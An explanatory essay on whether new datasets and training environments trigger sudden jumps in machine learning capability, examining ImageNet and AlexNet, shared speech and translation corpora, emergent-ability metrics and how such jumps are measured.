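# New datasets and environments as triggers of jumps in machine learning capability

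## What counts as a capability jump and as its trigger

In machine learning, a program gets its abilities from examples or practice instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most progress is gradual, but occasionally a system does far better than earlier results would have suggested. Researchers then argue about whether the cause was a better method, faster computers, or something new to learn from. Alexander Wissner-Gross's 2016 essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published on the website Edge, favors the last explanation and proposes that many breakthroughs were held back by a lack of good training data.

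The image database ImageNet shows how hard it is to identify what made a jump happen when it did. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released it in 2009, and from 2010 an annual contest invited research teams to write programs that name the object in a photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), written by the organisers, reports winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, got 16.4% wrong, while the runner-up got 26.2% wrong. Researchers had no other collection of labelled photographs as large and as carefully checked. But ImageNet had been available for three years, the network's basic design dated from the 1980s, and graphics chips had only recently become powerful enough to train a network of that size.

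### What a model learns from

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. AlexNet had 60 million. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. During training, the network takes in a photograph and gives a probability for each possible label. A procedure called backpropagation then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the right label more probable, and the program shifts all the weights a little in that direction. After enough photographs, the network can label pictures that were not in the training set. With too few, it can memorise the ones it has, which engineers call overfitting. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the reprint of their AlexNet paper, that even 1.2 million photographs were too few for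 60 million weights. They cropped and mirrored the pictures to get more examples.

Three inputs go into a trained model. Data are the examples, algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it, and compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the deep networks of the 1980s had disappointed because they needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". When one input is much scarcer than the others, it is the binding constraint, and adding more of the others brings little progress.

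Data can reach a model in several forms. A dataset is a fixed collection of examples to train on, such as ImageNet, which held 14,197,122 labelled images by 2014. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The annual ImageNet contest is one: the organisers keep the labels of the test photographs secret, and a program is wrong on a photograph if the true label is missing from its five best guesses. A training environment is a simulated setting in which the model acts, sees results and gets a score. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and an automatic grader compares its table with a reference solution. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely.

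The categories overlap. The ImageNet contest included training images as well as a test, and developers can use the same copy of Excel to train a model or to test one.

### Measuring a jump

A capability jump is an advance well ahead of the earlier trend. Its size is easiest to grasp in years:

> jump in years = (new score − score the trend predicted) ÷ the trend's yearly gain

On a hypothetical benchmark scored out of 100, the best score is 40 and has been rising by 4 points a year. The trend predicts 48 after two years, but a new system scores 68. That is 20 points above the trend, so at 4 points a year the result came five years early.

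*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, applied this arithmetic to ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives, chess programs and many other trends. Across 38 trends it found 88 jumps of more than ten years. One of the largest was nuclear weapons, which were about seven thousand years ahead in energy per weight of explosive. The group had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

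The trend in the formula depends partly on judgment. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier points before a new point can count as a jump. The researchers assume a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly show something else. One of them then judges whether the new point plainly departs from an established trend, which makes it a "robust" jump. Only 20 of the 88 passed that last check. The choice of curve can matter even more. The steamship Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes are expected to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if the trend is a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster.

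AlexNet's jump is also hard to measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of trend by raw error rate, four by the logarithm of the error and six by its inverse. Error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, so the next year's fall of 9.4 points equalled almost four years of progress at that rate. The three-year figure is very uncertain, though, because its baseline is the single step from 2010 to 2011. If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point lower, the jump would shrink to about a year and a half, and if it had been one point higher, the jump would grow to more than six years.

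None of these figures reaches ten years, even though this is probably the most famous advance in the field. The ten-year cut-off suits ships and bridges better than benchmarks, which soon become too easy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the contest's classification track closed in 2017, after seven years, with the winning error at 2.25%. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) offers a more useful yardstick. It fits a statistical model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, and estimates that at most about one improvement in fifty is ten times the size of recent ones, so jumps are rare but can't be ruled out.

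### Jumps that come from the metric

A score can also jump while the model's underlying ability improves smoothly. The debate about this grew out of work on "emergent" abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Those jumps are measured against model size rather than time, but developers tend to build larger models over time, so the same problem affects both kinds of jump.

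*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses arithmetic to explain how steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits. It then gets a whole L-digit answer right with probability p^L. For a ten-digit answer, as p rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. On a graph of perfect answers, the model seems to learn arithmetic suddenly.

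"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden gains in ability can come from how the ability is scored. When OpenAI's GPT-3 models were given credit for partly correct answers, their sudden gains in multiplication and addition became smooth. With a larger test, small models that had seemed to score zero were above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. Deliberately choosing a harsh enough score also produced "emergence" in image networks.

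The objection does not apply to every case. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that the partial-credit score is a strange measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 loses only one point for being 7,000 off. They also collect experiments in which the jump survives a smooth metric. In the most relevant one, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and trained models on the mixture. The models began to learn the facts in the biographies abruptly as model size increased, and also as the biographies' share of the mixture rose. Both transitions showed up in the loss, a continuous measure of prediction error. So a change in the data alone can produce a real discontinuity, at least in that laboratory setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise attributes some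 reported jumps, but not all, to the choice of metric.

All-or-nothing scores are still useful, since anyone adding numbers needs every digit right. But if a jump disappears under partial credit, its date depends on where the pass mark happened to be set, and a new dataset or environment may not have triggered it.

### How a release can cause a jump

The simplest way a new dataset or environment can trigger a jump is by giving a model material to learn from. Earlier collections of labelled photographs held tens of thousands of images, and a network with millions of weights would have memorised them. If a release triggers a jump this way, the gain should disappear when engineers train the same network on the old data.

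A release can also serve as a common measure of progress. *Introduction to Computer Vision* argues that progress comes from a shared competition rather than from a big labelled dataset alone, because in a competition every group trains on the same data and faces the same hidden test. A better method then scores higher, and other groups abandon their own approaches to copy it. On this account, a benchmark could cause a jump by directing research effort, even if it added no training data. It could also direct effort badly, toward whatever raises the score.

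Environments add a third way by supplying rewards. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and many kinds of work had no such score until someone built a grader. The score has to separate good attempts from bad ones. Barber and Denain report that a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, and some builders they interviewed ask for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

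Finally, a release can bring researchers together. The ImageNet contest drew entries from more than fifty institutions, and the organisers invited participants to share what they had learned at a yearly workshop. By 2014, two years after AlexNet, all the top contestants relied heavily on the same family of networks. Publishing the images without the contest would have supplied the same material, but researchers might not have copied each other's methods as quickly. ImageNet filled three of these roles, all except reward, so it is hard to tell from this case which mattered most.

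### Telling a trigger from a coincidence

The trigger of a jump is the input whose arrival determined when the jump happened. Without it, the jump would have come substantially later. A jump can also need inputs that did not trigger it. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that AlexNet would have been impossible without ImageNet, and equally impossible without CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that opened graphics chips to other kinds of calculation. Both can be necessary, but only the one that arrived last can be the trigger.

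Three tests help determine whether a release triggered a jump. The jump should come soon after the release. The other inputs should already have been available, so that only the release was missing. And there should be evidence of what happens without the release, ideally from an experiment that trains the same algorithm with the same compute on the older data. The third test deserves the most weight, because the first two concern only the order of events. Even a clean experiment, though, can show only that a result depended on a dataset, not how soon somebody else would have built a similar one.

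Growth in compute is the worst of three problems that can lead us to mistake a dataset for the trigger of a jump. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the cards' memory and how long they were willing to train were the main limits on its size. They expected better results simply from "waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". By their account, compute was still a constraint three years after ImageNet came out. Because compute has kept growing, faster chips arrive soon after almost any dataset, so a short lag between a dataset and a jump doesn't show whether the dataset or the chips caused it.

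Cause and effect may also run the other way, because people build datasets when the methods look ready. Environment makers, for example, want models to succeed occasionally at a task before training on it. If nobody trains on a task until models can sometimes do it, environments will always appear shortly before a jump, including jumps that were coming anyway. ImageNet is a partial exception. Few people backed the project while Li was building it, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, and most vision researchers of the period expected hand-designed systems to win, so it is hard to argue that she was responding to progress everyone could see.

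The last trap is selecting cases from memory. Wissner-Gross drew the cases in that essay from "the most publicized AI advances", and each of them relied on a dataset. But if a field puts out a notable dataset every year, every jump in that field will come within a year of one, whatever the cause. A fair count also has to start from the dataset releases and check how many led to a jump. Histories of the deep learning boom do not usually begin with TinyImages, which Antonio Torralba and colleagues published in 2008, a year before ImageNet. It had 80 million small pictures from the web, more than five times as many as ImageNet held in 2014, but nobody had checked the labels by hand, and many were wrong.

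## Shared speech and translation corpora, 1986–2009

In the 1980s, US government funders of speech recognition adopted public training data, a hidden test and a yearly ranking, mainly to avoid funding another oversold research programme. The ImageNet contest used the same arrangement when it began in 2010.

The charge of overselling came from John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. A committee he chaired reported in 1966 that machine translation had given the government little for its money, and American funding for the subject nearly vanished. Pierce then criticised speech recognition, and his complaint about "glamour and deceit" affected both fields for years. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Charles Wayne of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, with reviving funding in the mid-1980s. Wayne made evaluation the priority, and Church thinks no other kind of programme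 could have found funding in America at the time. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, trace benchmarking in machine learning to the same desire among funders to know what their grants had achieved.

This arrangement of shared data and a hidden test became known as the common task method. In speech the referee who scored the entries was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). DARPA's researchers planned the first tests in autumn 1986, and at a meeting in March 1987 the company BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers. The score was the word error rate:

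> word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "list all cruisers" and the program writes "list tall cruisers and", it has one wrong word and one extra word for three spoken words, an error rate of 67%.

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has said that error in such programmes tends to fall by a fixed percentage each year until it levels off, usually through many small improvements. If he is right, a shared corpus (a dataset of text or recordings) should lead to gradual progress rather than a sudden jump.

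### Four speech corpora

For a long time, speech researchers had few recordings they could all obtain. The first widely shared collection, TIMIT, came out in 1988. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)* describes 630 speakers from eight American dialect regions, each reading ten sentences. At about three seconds a sentence, that is about five hours of speech. Researchers used TIMIT mainly for work on individual speech sounds. The consortium was founded in 1992. According to Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, its founders wanted to fix the shortage of shareable data that was holding research back.

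The standard recogniser of the period scored each candidate sentence twice. An acoustic model, which had learned from recordings with transcripts, estimated how likely those words were to produce the recorded sounds. A language model, which had learned from text, estimated how likely the words were to occur in that order. The program multiplied the two and printed the best candidate. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected the results on the main corpora and set them beside human listeners:

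| Corpus | Contents | Speech | Best machine error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read queries to a naval database, 1,000-word vocabulary | 4 hours, 109 speakers | about 20%, then 3.6% roughly four years later | 0.1% |
| Wall Street Journal, later North American Business News | Read sentences from business publications | 12 hours, later 62 | 6.6% in 1995, with a good microphone | about 0.4% |
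| Switchboard | Telephone conversations between strangers | 2 hours, later 240 | about 67%, then about 40% | about 4% |

The drop on Resource Management averaged about 35% a year. Switchboard's early drop lasted about two years and averaged roughly 23% a year. Both declines were fast, but neither contained a single leap.

New corpora appear in this record as setbacks. Managers moved researchers to harder material whenever they saw substantial progress, according to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an account of NIST's testing programme. In *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, Pallett described plans to move from Resource Management to a large corpus based on the Wall Street Journal. The move to conversational speech came after that. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (1993) lists about 2,400 telephone calls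 among 543 people, which Texas Instruments collected in 1990 and 1991. The calls were hard to recognise because people do not talk the way they read aloud. In an experiment Lippmann describes, volunteers held a conversation and later read its transcript aloud. The machine got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8% in the reading.

The corpora mattered because nobody could tune a recogniser for casual speech without recordings of it. But Lippmann attributes the fall in error rates on Switchboard to both more training data and better adaptation and modelling techniques, and nobody in this period seems to have measured the effect of the data separately from that of the techniques.

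The effect of faster computers is also hard to isolate. The best clue is NIST's 1998 test on radio and television news, where the lowest error rate was 13.5%, down from 27% in a 1995 pilot. The winning system took around 2,000 times as long as the recording to transcribe it, or 250 days of processing for three hours of test audio. Another team's system took about ten times the length of the recording and had an error rate of 16.1%, so it used about 1/200 of the processing time and its error rate was only 2.6 percentage points higher. If chips double in speed every eighteen months to two years, a 200-fold gain takes eleven to fifteen years, so hardware growth alone can't explain much of the three-year decline at the transcription stage. It could still explain a good deal at the training stage, where the same programmes were moving to language models built from more than 300 million words of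 text.

### Translation from the Canadian parliamentary record

IBM's speech researchers carried the same arithmetic over to translation. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, treat a French sentence f as if it had started out as an English sentence e and somehow got garbled. The program looks for the English that most probably lay behind it:

> best translation = the e that makes P(e) × P(f given e) largest

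P(e) is a language model, as in speech recognition. Estimating P(f given e) requires knowing which French words correspond to which English ones, and IBM's program learned this from pairs of translated sentences, without a dictionary.

Suppose the program's only data are "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur". It doesn't know at first which words match, so in each pair it splits the credit for every French word equally between the two English words. But "la" appears with "the" twice, so after one pass the program gives "the" a 50% probability of becoming "la" and only 25% each for "maison" and "fleur". On the next pass it splits the credit according to these new probabilities. "The" is now less likely than "house" to become "maison", so "house" gets more of the credit for it. The probability that "the" becomes "la" rises to 60%, then 69%, and continues to climb. With enough sentences,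 the same process matches words across the vocabulary.

Applying this to real language requires millions of faithfully translated sentences. The Canadian parliament publishes its debates in English and French, and IBM had a digital copy. The team extracted about three million sentence pairs, matching them largely by length, because long sentences usually have long translations. The program learned translations specific to parliamentary debate. It assigned a 99% probability to "bravo" as the translation of "hear", because the French record prints "Bravo!" where English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!"

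The parliamentary record was necessary, but it doesn't explain the timing by itself. The debates had appeared in both languages since the nineteenth century, and the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested a statistical approach to translation in 1949. Brown and colleagues attribute the forty-year wait to weak computers as well as the lack of machine-readable text, and they note that computers had become about 100,000 times faster since 1950. Both constraints eased at roughly the same time. The first results were also modest. On 73 test sentences with a small vocabulary, the program produced an acceptable translation a little under half the time. In DARPA's tests a few years later, IBM's system wrote more fluent English than the rule-based commercial program Systran, but kept less of the meaning.

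The effect on research habits was larger than on translation quality. Church and Liberman (2021) recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that very few papers at the field's main conferences were statistical in 1990, and nearly all were ten years later.

### More text for the same algorithms

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), by Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research, was the clearest test in this period of whether more text or a better algorithm helps more. The task was to pick the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle" or "then" and "than". It needs no hand labeling, because any well-edited text already contains the right choice. Earlier work on the problem had used at most a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts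 and literature. They trained four simple learning algorithms on increasingly large portions of this text and tested them on a million words from the Wall Street Journal.

All four algorithms kept improving by a fairly steady amount with each tenfold increase in text, and none had levelled off at a billion words. The differences between them were small compared with the gain from more text. Their ranking also changed as the text grew, so comparing them on a million words would have been a poor guide to which one to use. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between developing algorithms and building corpora.

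On this evidence, data improves a model smoothly, but a large enough release can still cause a jump. A release that takes researchers from a million words to a billion gives them three tenfold increases at once. However, most tasks have no ready-made labels, and some of the models also grew with the corpus, so even here more data meant more computing.

Google's 2005 translation result looks like a jump of this kind. NIST ran an annual contest in translating news from Arabic and Chinese, scored by BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many short word sequences a translation shares with human ones. On Arabic, Google scored 0.513 and the next best entry, from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, scored 0.466. The gap between second and fifth place was only 0.031, and the rule-based system Systran scored 0.108. Google also won on Chinese, by 0.353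 to 0.307.

Wissner-Gross includes this result among his dataset breakthroughs, and Google did have far more English text than a university could collect. But it also had far more computers, as well as Franz Och, one of the leading designers of statistical translation systems, who had joined in 2004 from the institute that came second. Google was a new entrant and brought all three advantages to the contest at once, so it's impossible to tell from the ranking how much each contributed. NIST also changed the test material each year, which makes it hard to say how many years ahead of trend the winning score was.

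In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira draw a general lesson from this experience. They argue that speech recognition and translation are no easier than other language problems, but went better because people transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons, so huge numbers of finished examples already exist. Nobody outside a laboratory routinely marks up the grammar of sentences, so projects that depend on such markup stay small. They advise choosing tasks where the data occurs naturally and preferring a simple model with a lot of data over a clever one with little. They also cite a program that fills holes in photographs using pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of pictures and well with millions.

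I would take the first half of this more seriously than the second.

The essay's point about naturally occurring data explains well which fields advanced first. Its preference for simple models lasted only about two years before failing in speech recognition, one of its examples.

### Old recordings, new networks

By the late 2000s, work on conversational speech had slowed. Saon, Kurata and colleagues report in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that NIST's telephone test sets from 2002 to 2004 went unused for more than a decade. The recordings and scoring were still available.

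In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, a Microsoft team (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) replaced the statistical formulas in the acoustic model with a neural network, and error on one telephone speech test fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. A follow-up with the same title (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012) gives the details. The old and new systems learned from the same 309 hours of speech from Switchboard, a corpus that had been available for about eighteen years, so new data cannot explain the difference.

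This one-step cut of a third overstates the improvement over the best available system. The same group had an older recogniser that was trained on 2,000 hours of speech and went over each recording several times, adapting to the speaker. Its error rate on that test was 18.6%, practically level with the new network's. The network did better on a second test, with 16.1% against 17.1%, but worse on a third, with 27.5% against 25.2%. Its main advantage at first was that it reached similar accuracy with about a sixth of the data and without the extra passes.

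Researchers had tried neural networks for speech in the early 1990s, with one or two hidden layers (the intermediate stages of calculation between the sound and the answer). The 2011 network had seven. When the Microsoft team put the same number of weights in a single layer, the error rate rose by five percentage points. Yu and colleagues write that deep networks became trainable because of affordable graphics chips and a procedure from Geoffrey Hinton's group for setting the weights before the main training. They also found another way to set the initial weights that could replace Hinton's, which suggests the chips were the scarcer input, though they did not test this directly. Church and Liberman also credit better training methods and powerful graphics chips. They add that shared benchmarks helped neural networks gain acceptance, because doubters had previously had no good way to check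 whether the networks worked.

The best error rate on the Switchboard portion of NIST's 2000 test then fell from 14% to 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8% within a few years, and Saon and colleagues at IBM reached 5.5% in 2017. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) attribute their Microsoft system's 5.8% to careful engineering of network types whose basic structures had "been well known for a long period".

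More speech still helped. The IBM team trained one of its networks first on 300 hours of Switchboard and then on about 2,000 hours, most of it from Fisher, a telephone corpus from the early 2000s that was by then more than ten years old. Error fell from 11.4% to 9.2%, a drop of about a fifth with nearly seven times the data.

The claim of human parity depends on which transcribers and recordings are used. Microsoft sent the test recordings through its usual commercial transcription service, which got 5.9% of the words wrong, slightly more than the machine did. IBM hired transcribers who listened several times and had a senior colleague check their work, and the best of them got 5.1% wrong. Both figures are above the 4% that researchers had quoted for years, which Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication". The test was also easier for machines than it looked, because 36 of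 its 40 speakers appear in the training data. On calls between friends and relatives, which the training recordings matched less well, IBM's system got 10.3% wrong and its best transcriber 6.8%.

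## ImageNet and image recognition, 2001–2017

Researchers working on face detection in photographs argued about data years before ImageNet. The best face detectors were already accurate in 2001, but slow. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) described a detector that could search 15 small frames a second on an ordinary PC, and it is the one textbooks still teach.

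### Face detection and its negative examples

The detector slides a square window over the picture at many positions and sizes and decides whether each window holds a face. To decide, it compares the total brightness of neighboring rectangles by subtracting one from the other. The first comparison it learned is between the eyes and the upper cheeks, because the eyes are usually darker. A learning algorithm chose 6,061 such comparisons from more than 180,000 candidates and arranged them in 38 stages. The detector rejects a window as soon as it fails a stage, so the average window needs only about ten comparisons.

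That made the detector about 15 times as fast as the quickest earlier one, but it was no more accurate overall. With 31 false alarms across 130 test photographs, it found 88.4% of the faces, compared with 86.0% for an older neural network from Carnegie Mellon. With 65 false alarms, it found 92.0%, compared with 94.4% for a far slower detector.

Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher, thinks the real advance came from the data. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* reports a 2024 lecture in which he said that three face detectors with different algorithms performed about equally well in those years. On this account, the improvement came from realising that a detector needs examples of things that are not faces.

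A simple early version of the Viola–Jones face detector wrongly accepted one window in 14,084. The 130 test photographs contain 75 million windows and only 507 faces, so at that rate the detector would report more than 5,000 faces that aren't there. Training on random patches of wall and sky does little to fix this, because the detector already rejects them. Viola and Jones therefore ran the partly built detector over 9,544 photographs without faces and used its mistakes, up to 10,000 for each stage, to train the next stage alongside their 4,916 pictures of faces.

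The Carnegie Mellon network had already been trained on its own false alarms in the same way, which fits Efros's claim that the shared data mattered more than the differing algorithms. But the account of the lecture describes no experiment that left out the negative examples. It is also debatable whether these examples count as data, since the training procedure itself collected them. No release of a face dataset determined when these advances happened. The jump in 2001 was in speed, and it came from the algorithm.

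Efros had a better-controlled case from work on guessing where a photograph was taken. Google researchers beat one of Efros's earlier programs with a neural network, but they had also used more photographs. Efros, who was reviewing their paper, asked them to try simply finding the most similar pictures in the same larger collection and copying their locations. This did about as well as the network. ImageNet was a harder test of the same idea, because every entrant had the same data and their results differed widely.

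### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton built *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) on WordNet, a database that sorts English words into concepts and arranges the concepts in a tree. A husky, for example, is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a canine, and so on up to mammal. WordNet has about 80,000 noun concepts, and the group set out to find 500 to 1,000 good photographs for most of them.

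The ImageNet team collected candidate pictures from image search engines, but only about one in ten results was correct at the time. Each engine also capped the number of results, so the team ran extra queries that added words for broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per concept.

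Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, then compared the candidate pictures with a definition and picked out the ones that matched. Several people voted on each picture, and some concepts needed more votes than others. Two yes votes and no dissent made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. The team measured these odds for each concept on a sample of pictures, with at least ten voters per picture, and then collected as many votes as the concept needed. Independent checkers reviewed 80 concepts and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

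The first version of ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures covering 5,247 concepts. Deng and colleagues hoped to have about 50 million within two years, but five years later ImageNet had about 14 million.

The same paper includes a small experiment on label quality. It tested a simple method that gives a picture the most common label among the 100 most similar pictures. The method was run on both the raw search results and the cleaned collection, with all pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and it recognised animals better with the cleaned pictures. A different method that used the full-size photographs did substantially better again. ImageNet therefore improved the results of older techniques right away, though nothing in 2009 looked like a jump.

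### The contest, year by year

PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in recognizing objects in photographs, had already started in 2005. In 2010 it had 20 kinds of object and 19,737 images, while the ImageNet contest had 1,000 kinds and about 1.46 million images. According to *Academic competitions* (2023), participants struggled with this scale in the first two ImageNet contests.

| Year | Winner | Top-five error | Share of previous year's errors removed |
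|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | 46% |

AI Impacts calculated that, on the 2010–2011 trend, the contest would have reached AlexNet's score in about 2015, three years later than it did. The actual 2015 winner had an error rate of 3.57%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* cites results for two human annotators, the better of whom had an error rate of 5.1%.

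The last column of the table suggests that AlexNet was more than a three-year jump, because it was also the start of a steeper trend. Before 2012 the winners removed about 10% of the remaining errors in a year, and afterwards they removed 30% to 50% every year.

Error rates from different years are not strictly comparable, because the organisers changed some of the categories. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 321 of the 1,000 changed in 2011, and that another 90 were replaced with dog breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions. The Xerox team's error rose slightly, from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012, so the test may have become a little harder, in which case the comparison understates AlexNet's lead.

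The data did not change from 2012 to 2014, so a new dataset cannot explain the fall in the winning error from 16.4% to 6.7%. The design of the networks changed a lot. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained ResNet with up to 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Training runs also grew. An Oxford team that came second in 2014 trained each network for two to three weeks on four newer graphics cards.

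In the contest's object detection task, where a program must draw a box around every object, the organisers could separate the effect of more data from that of better methods. Between 2013 and 2014, the training set grew and the winning score nearly doubled, from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100. When an Amsterdam team trained its unchanged 2013 program on the 2014 data, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3, and the team's new program scored 32.0 on the same data. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that the extra data added one to four points and that most of the rise came from better algorithms.

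### What AlexNet was

AlexNet was a convolutional neural network. Kunihiko Fukushima described an early form of the design in 1980, and Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs later trained such networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

Convolutional layers need far fewer weights than ordinary, fully connected ones. AlexNet took in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so each unit in a fully connected first layer would have needed 150,528 weights. But each filter in AlexNet's first layer covered a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels, which took 363 weights, and the network applied those same weights across the whole picture. A filter that responded to vertical edges could therefore detect them anywhere. Later layers applied filters to the output of earlier layers, so they could respond to textures and eventually to parts of objects. AlexNet had five convolutional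 layers, followed by three fully connected ones that held most of its weights.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580s, video game cards with three gigabytes of memory each. It was too big for one card, so they split it between the two. Training went through all the pictures about 90 times. The contest entry averaged the answers of five such networks. A single network got 18.2% wrong and would still have won by eight percentage points.

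In the other leading entries in 2012, engineers wrote formulas that described the edges and colours in a picture, and a fairly simple learning algorithm then sorted the descriptions into categories. A neural network learns both steps from the pictures.

### Chips, techniques or data

Convolutional networks trained on graphics cards had already won outside ImageNet. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA used graphics cards to train such networks up to 60 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. That August they won a contest to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Their program misclassified 0.54% of the images, while human volunteers misclassified 1.16% on average. The dataset had about 50,000 pictures, roughly one twenty-fifth of the ImageNet training set.

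The main ingredients of AlexNet, other than ImageNet, were working more than a year earlier. They were enough for a narrow subject like traffic signs, which are flat, rigid and designed to be easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles in just ten categories, the same group's networks misclassified 19.5% of the images. That was the best published result, but it was far worse than human performance.

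AlexNet's techniques are the next candidate. Krizhevsky and colleagues removed some of them one at a time and reported the effect on the 2010 contest images:

- Without a step that evens out the strength of neighbouring filters' responses, top-five error rose by 1.2 points.
- With half as many filters in each convolutional layer, so that the network fitted on one card, it rose by 1.2 points.
- With a plainer way of shrinking the picture between layers, it rose by 0.3 points.
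- Without any one of the middle layers, the error on the program's single best guess rose by about two points.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in 2012 that their network overfitted badly if they left out either of two techniques, though they gave no figures for the effect. One was cropping and mirroring the training pictures. The other was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each training picture, so that no unit can rely on particular others.

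The best previously published top-five error on the 2010 images was 25.7%, and AlexNet's was 17.0%. The three techniques with a measured effect on top-five error add up to 2.7 points of that 8.7-point gap. This sum is crude because techniques interact, but no single technique seems to account for AlexNet's improvement. Both results used the same data, so the whole gap on these images came from the network and the computing behind it.

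Several groups tested how much the ImageNet data mattered by training networks without it on older, smaller datasets. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2013) used Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, collections of photographs in about 100 and 256 categories. They compared a close relative of AlexNet trained only on those pictures with one trained first on ImageNet, replacing only its last layer. For PASCAL, Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley built R-CNN, which cuts about 2,000 promising regions out of each photograph and runs each one through a network. They trained the network on ImageNet and then adjusted it on PASCAL. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) also trained the R-CNN network on PASCAL's pictures alone. The PASCAL scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The Caltech scores are the percentage of pictures classified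 correctly.

| Test | Best older method | Network trained on the test's own pictures | Network trained on ImageNet first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 30 training pictures per category | 84.3 | 46.5 | 86.5 |
| Caltech-256, 60 training pictures per category | 55.2 | 38.8 | 74.2 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, object detection | about 34 | 40.7 | 54.2 |

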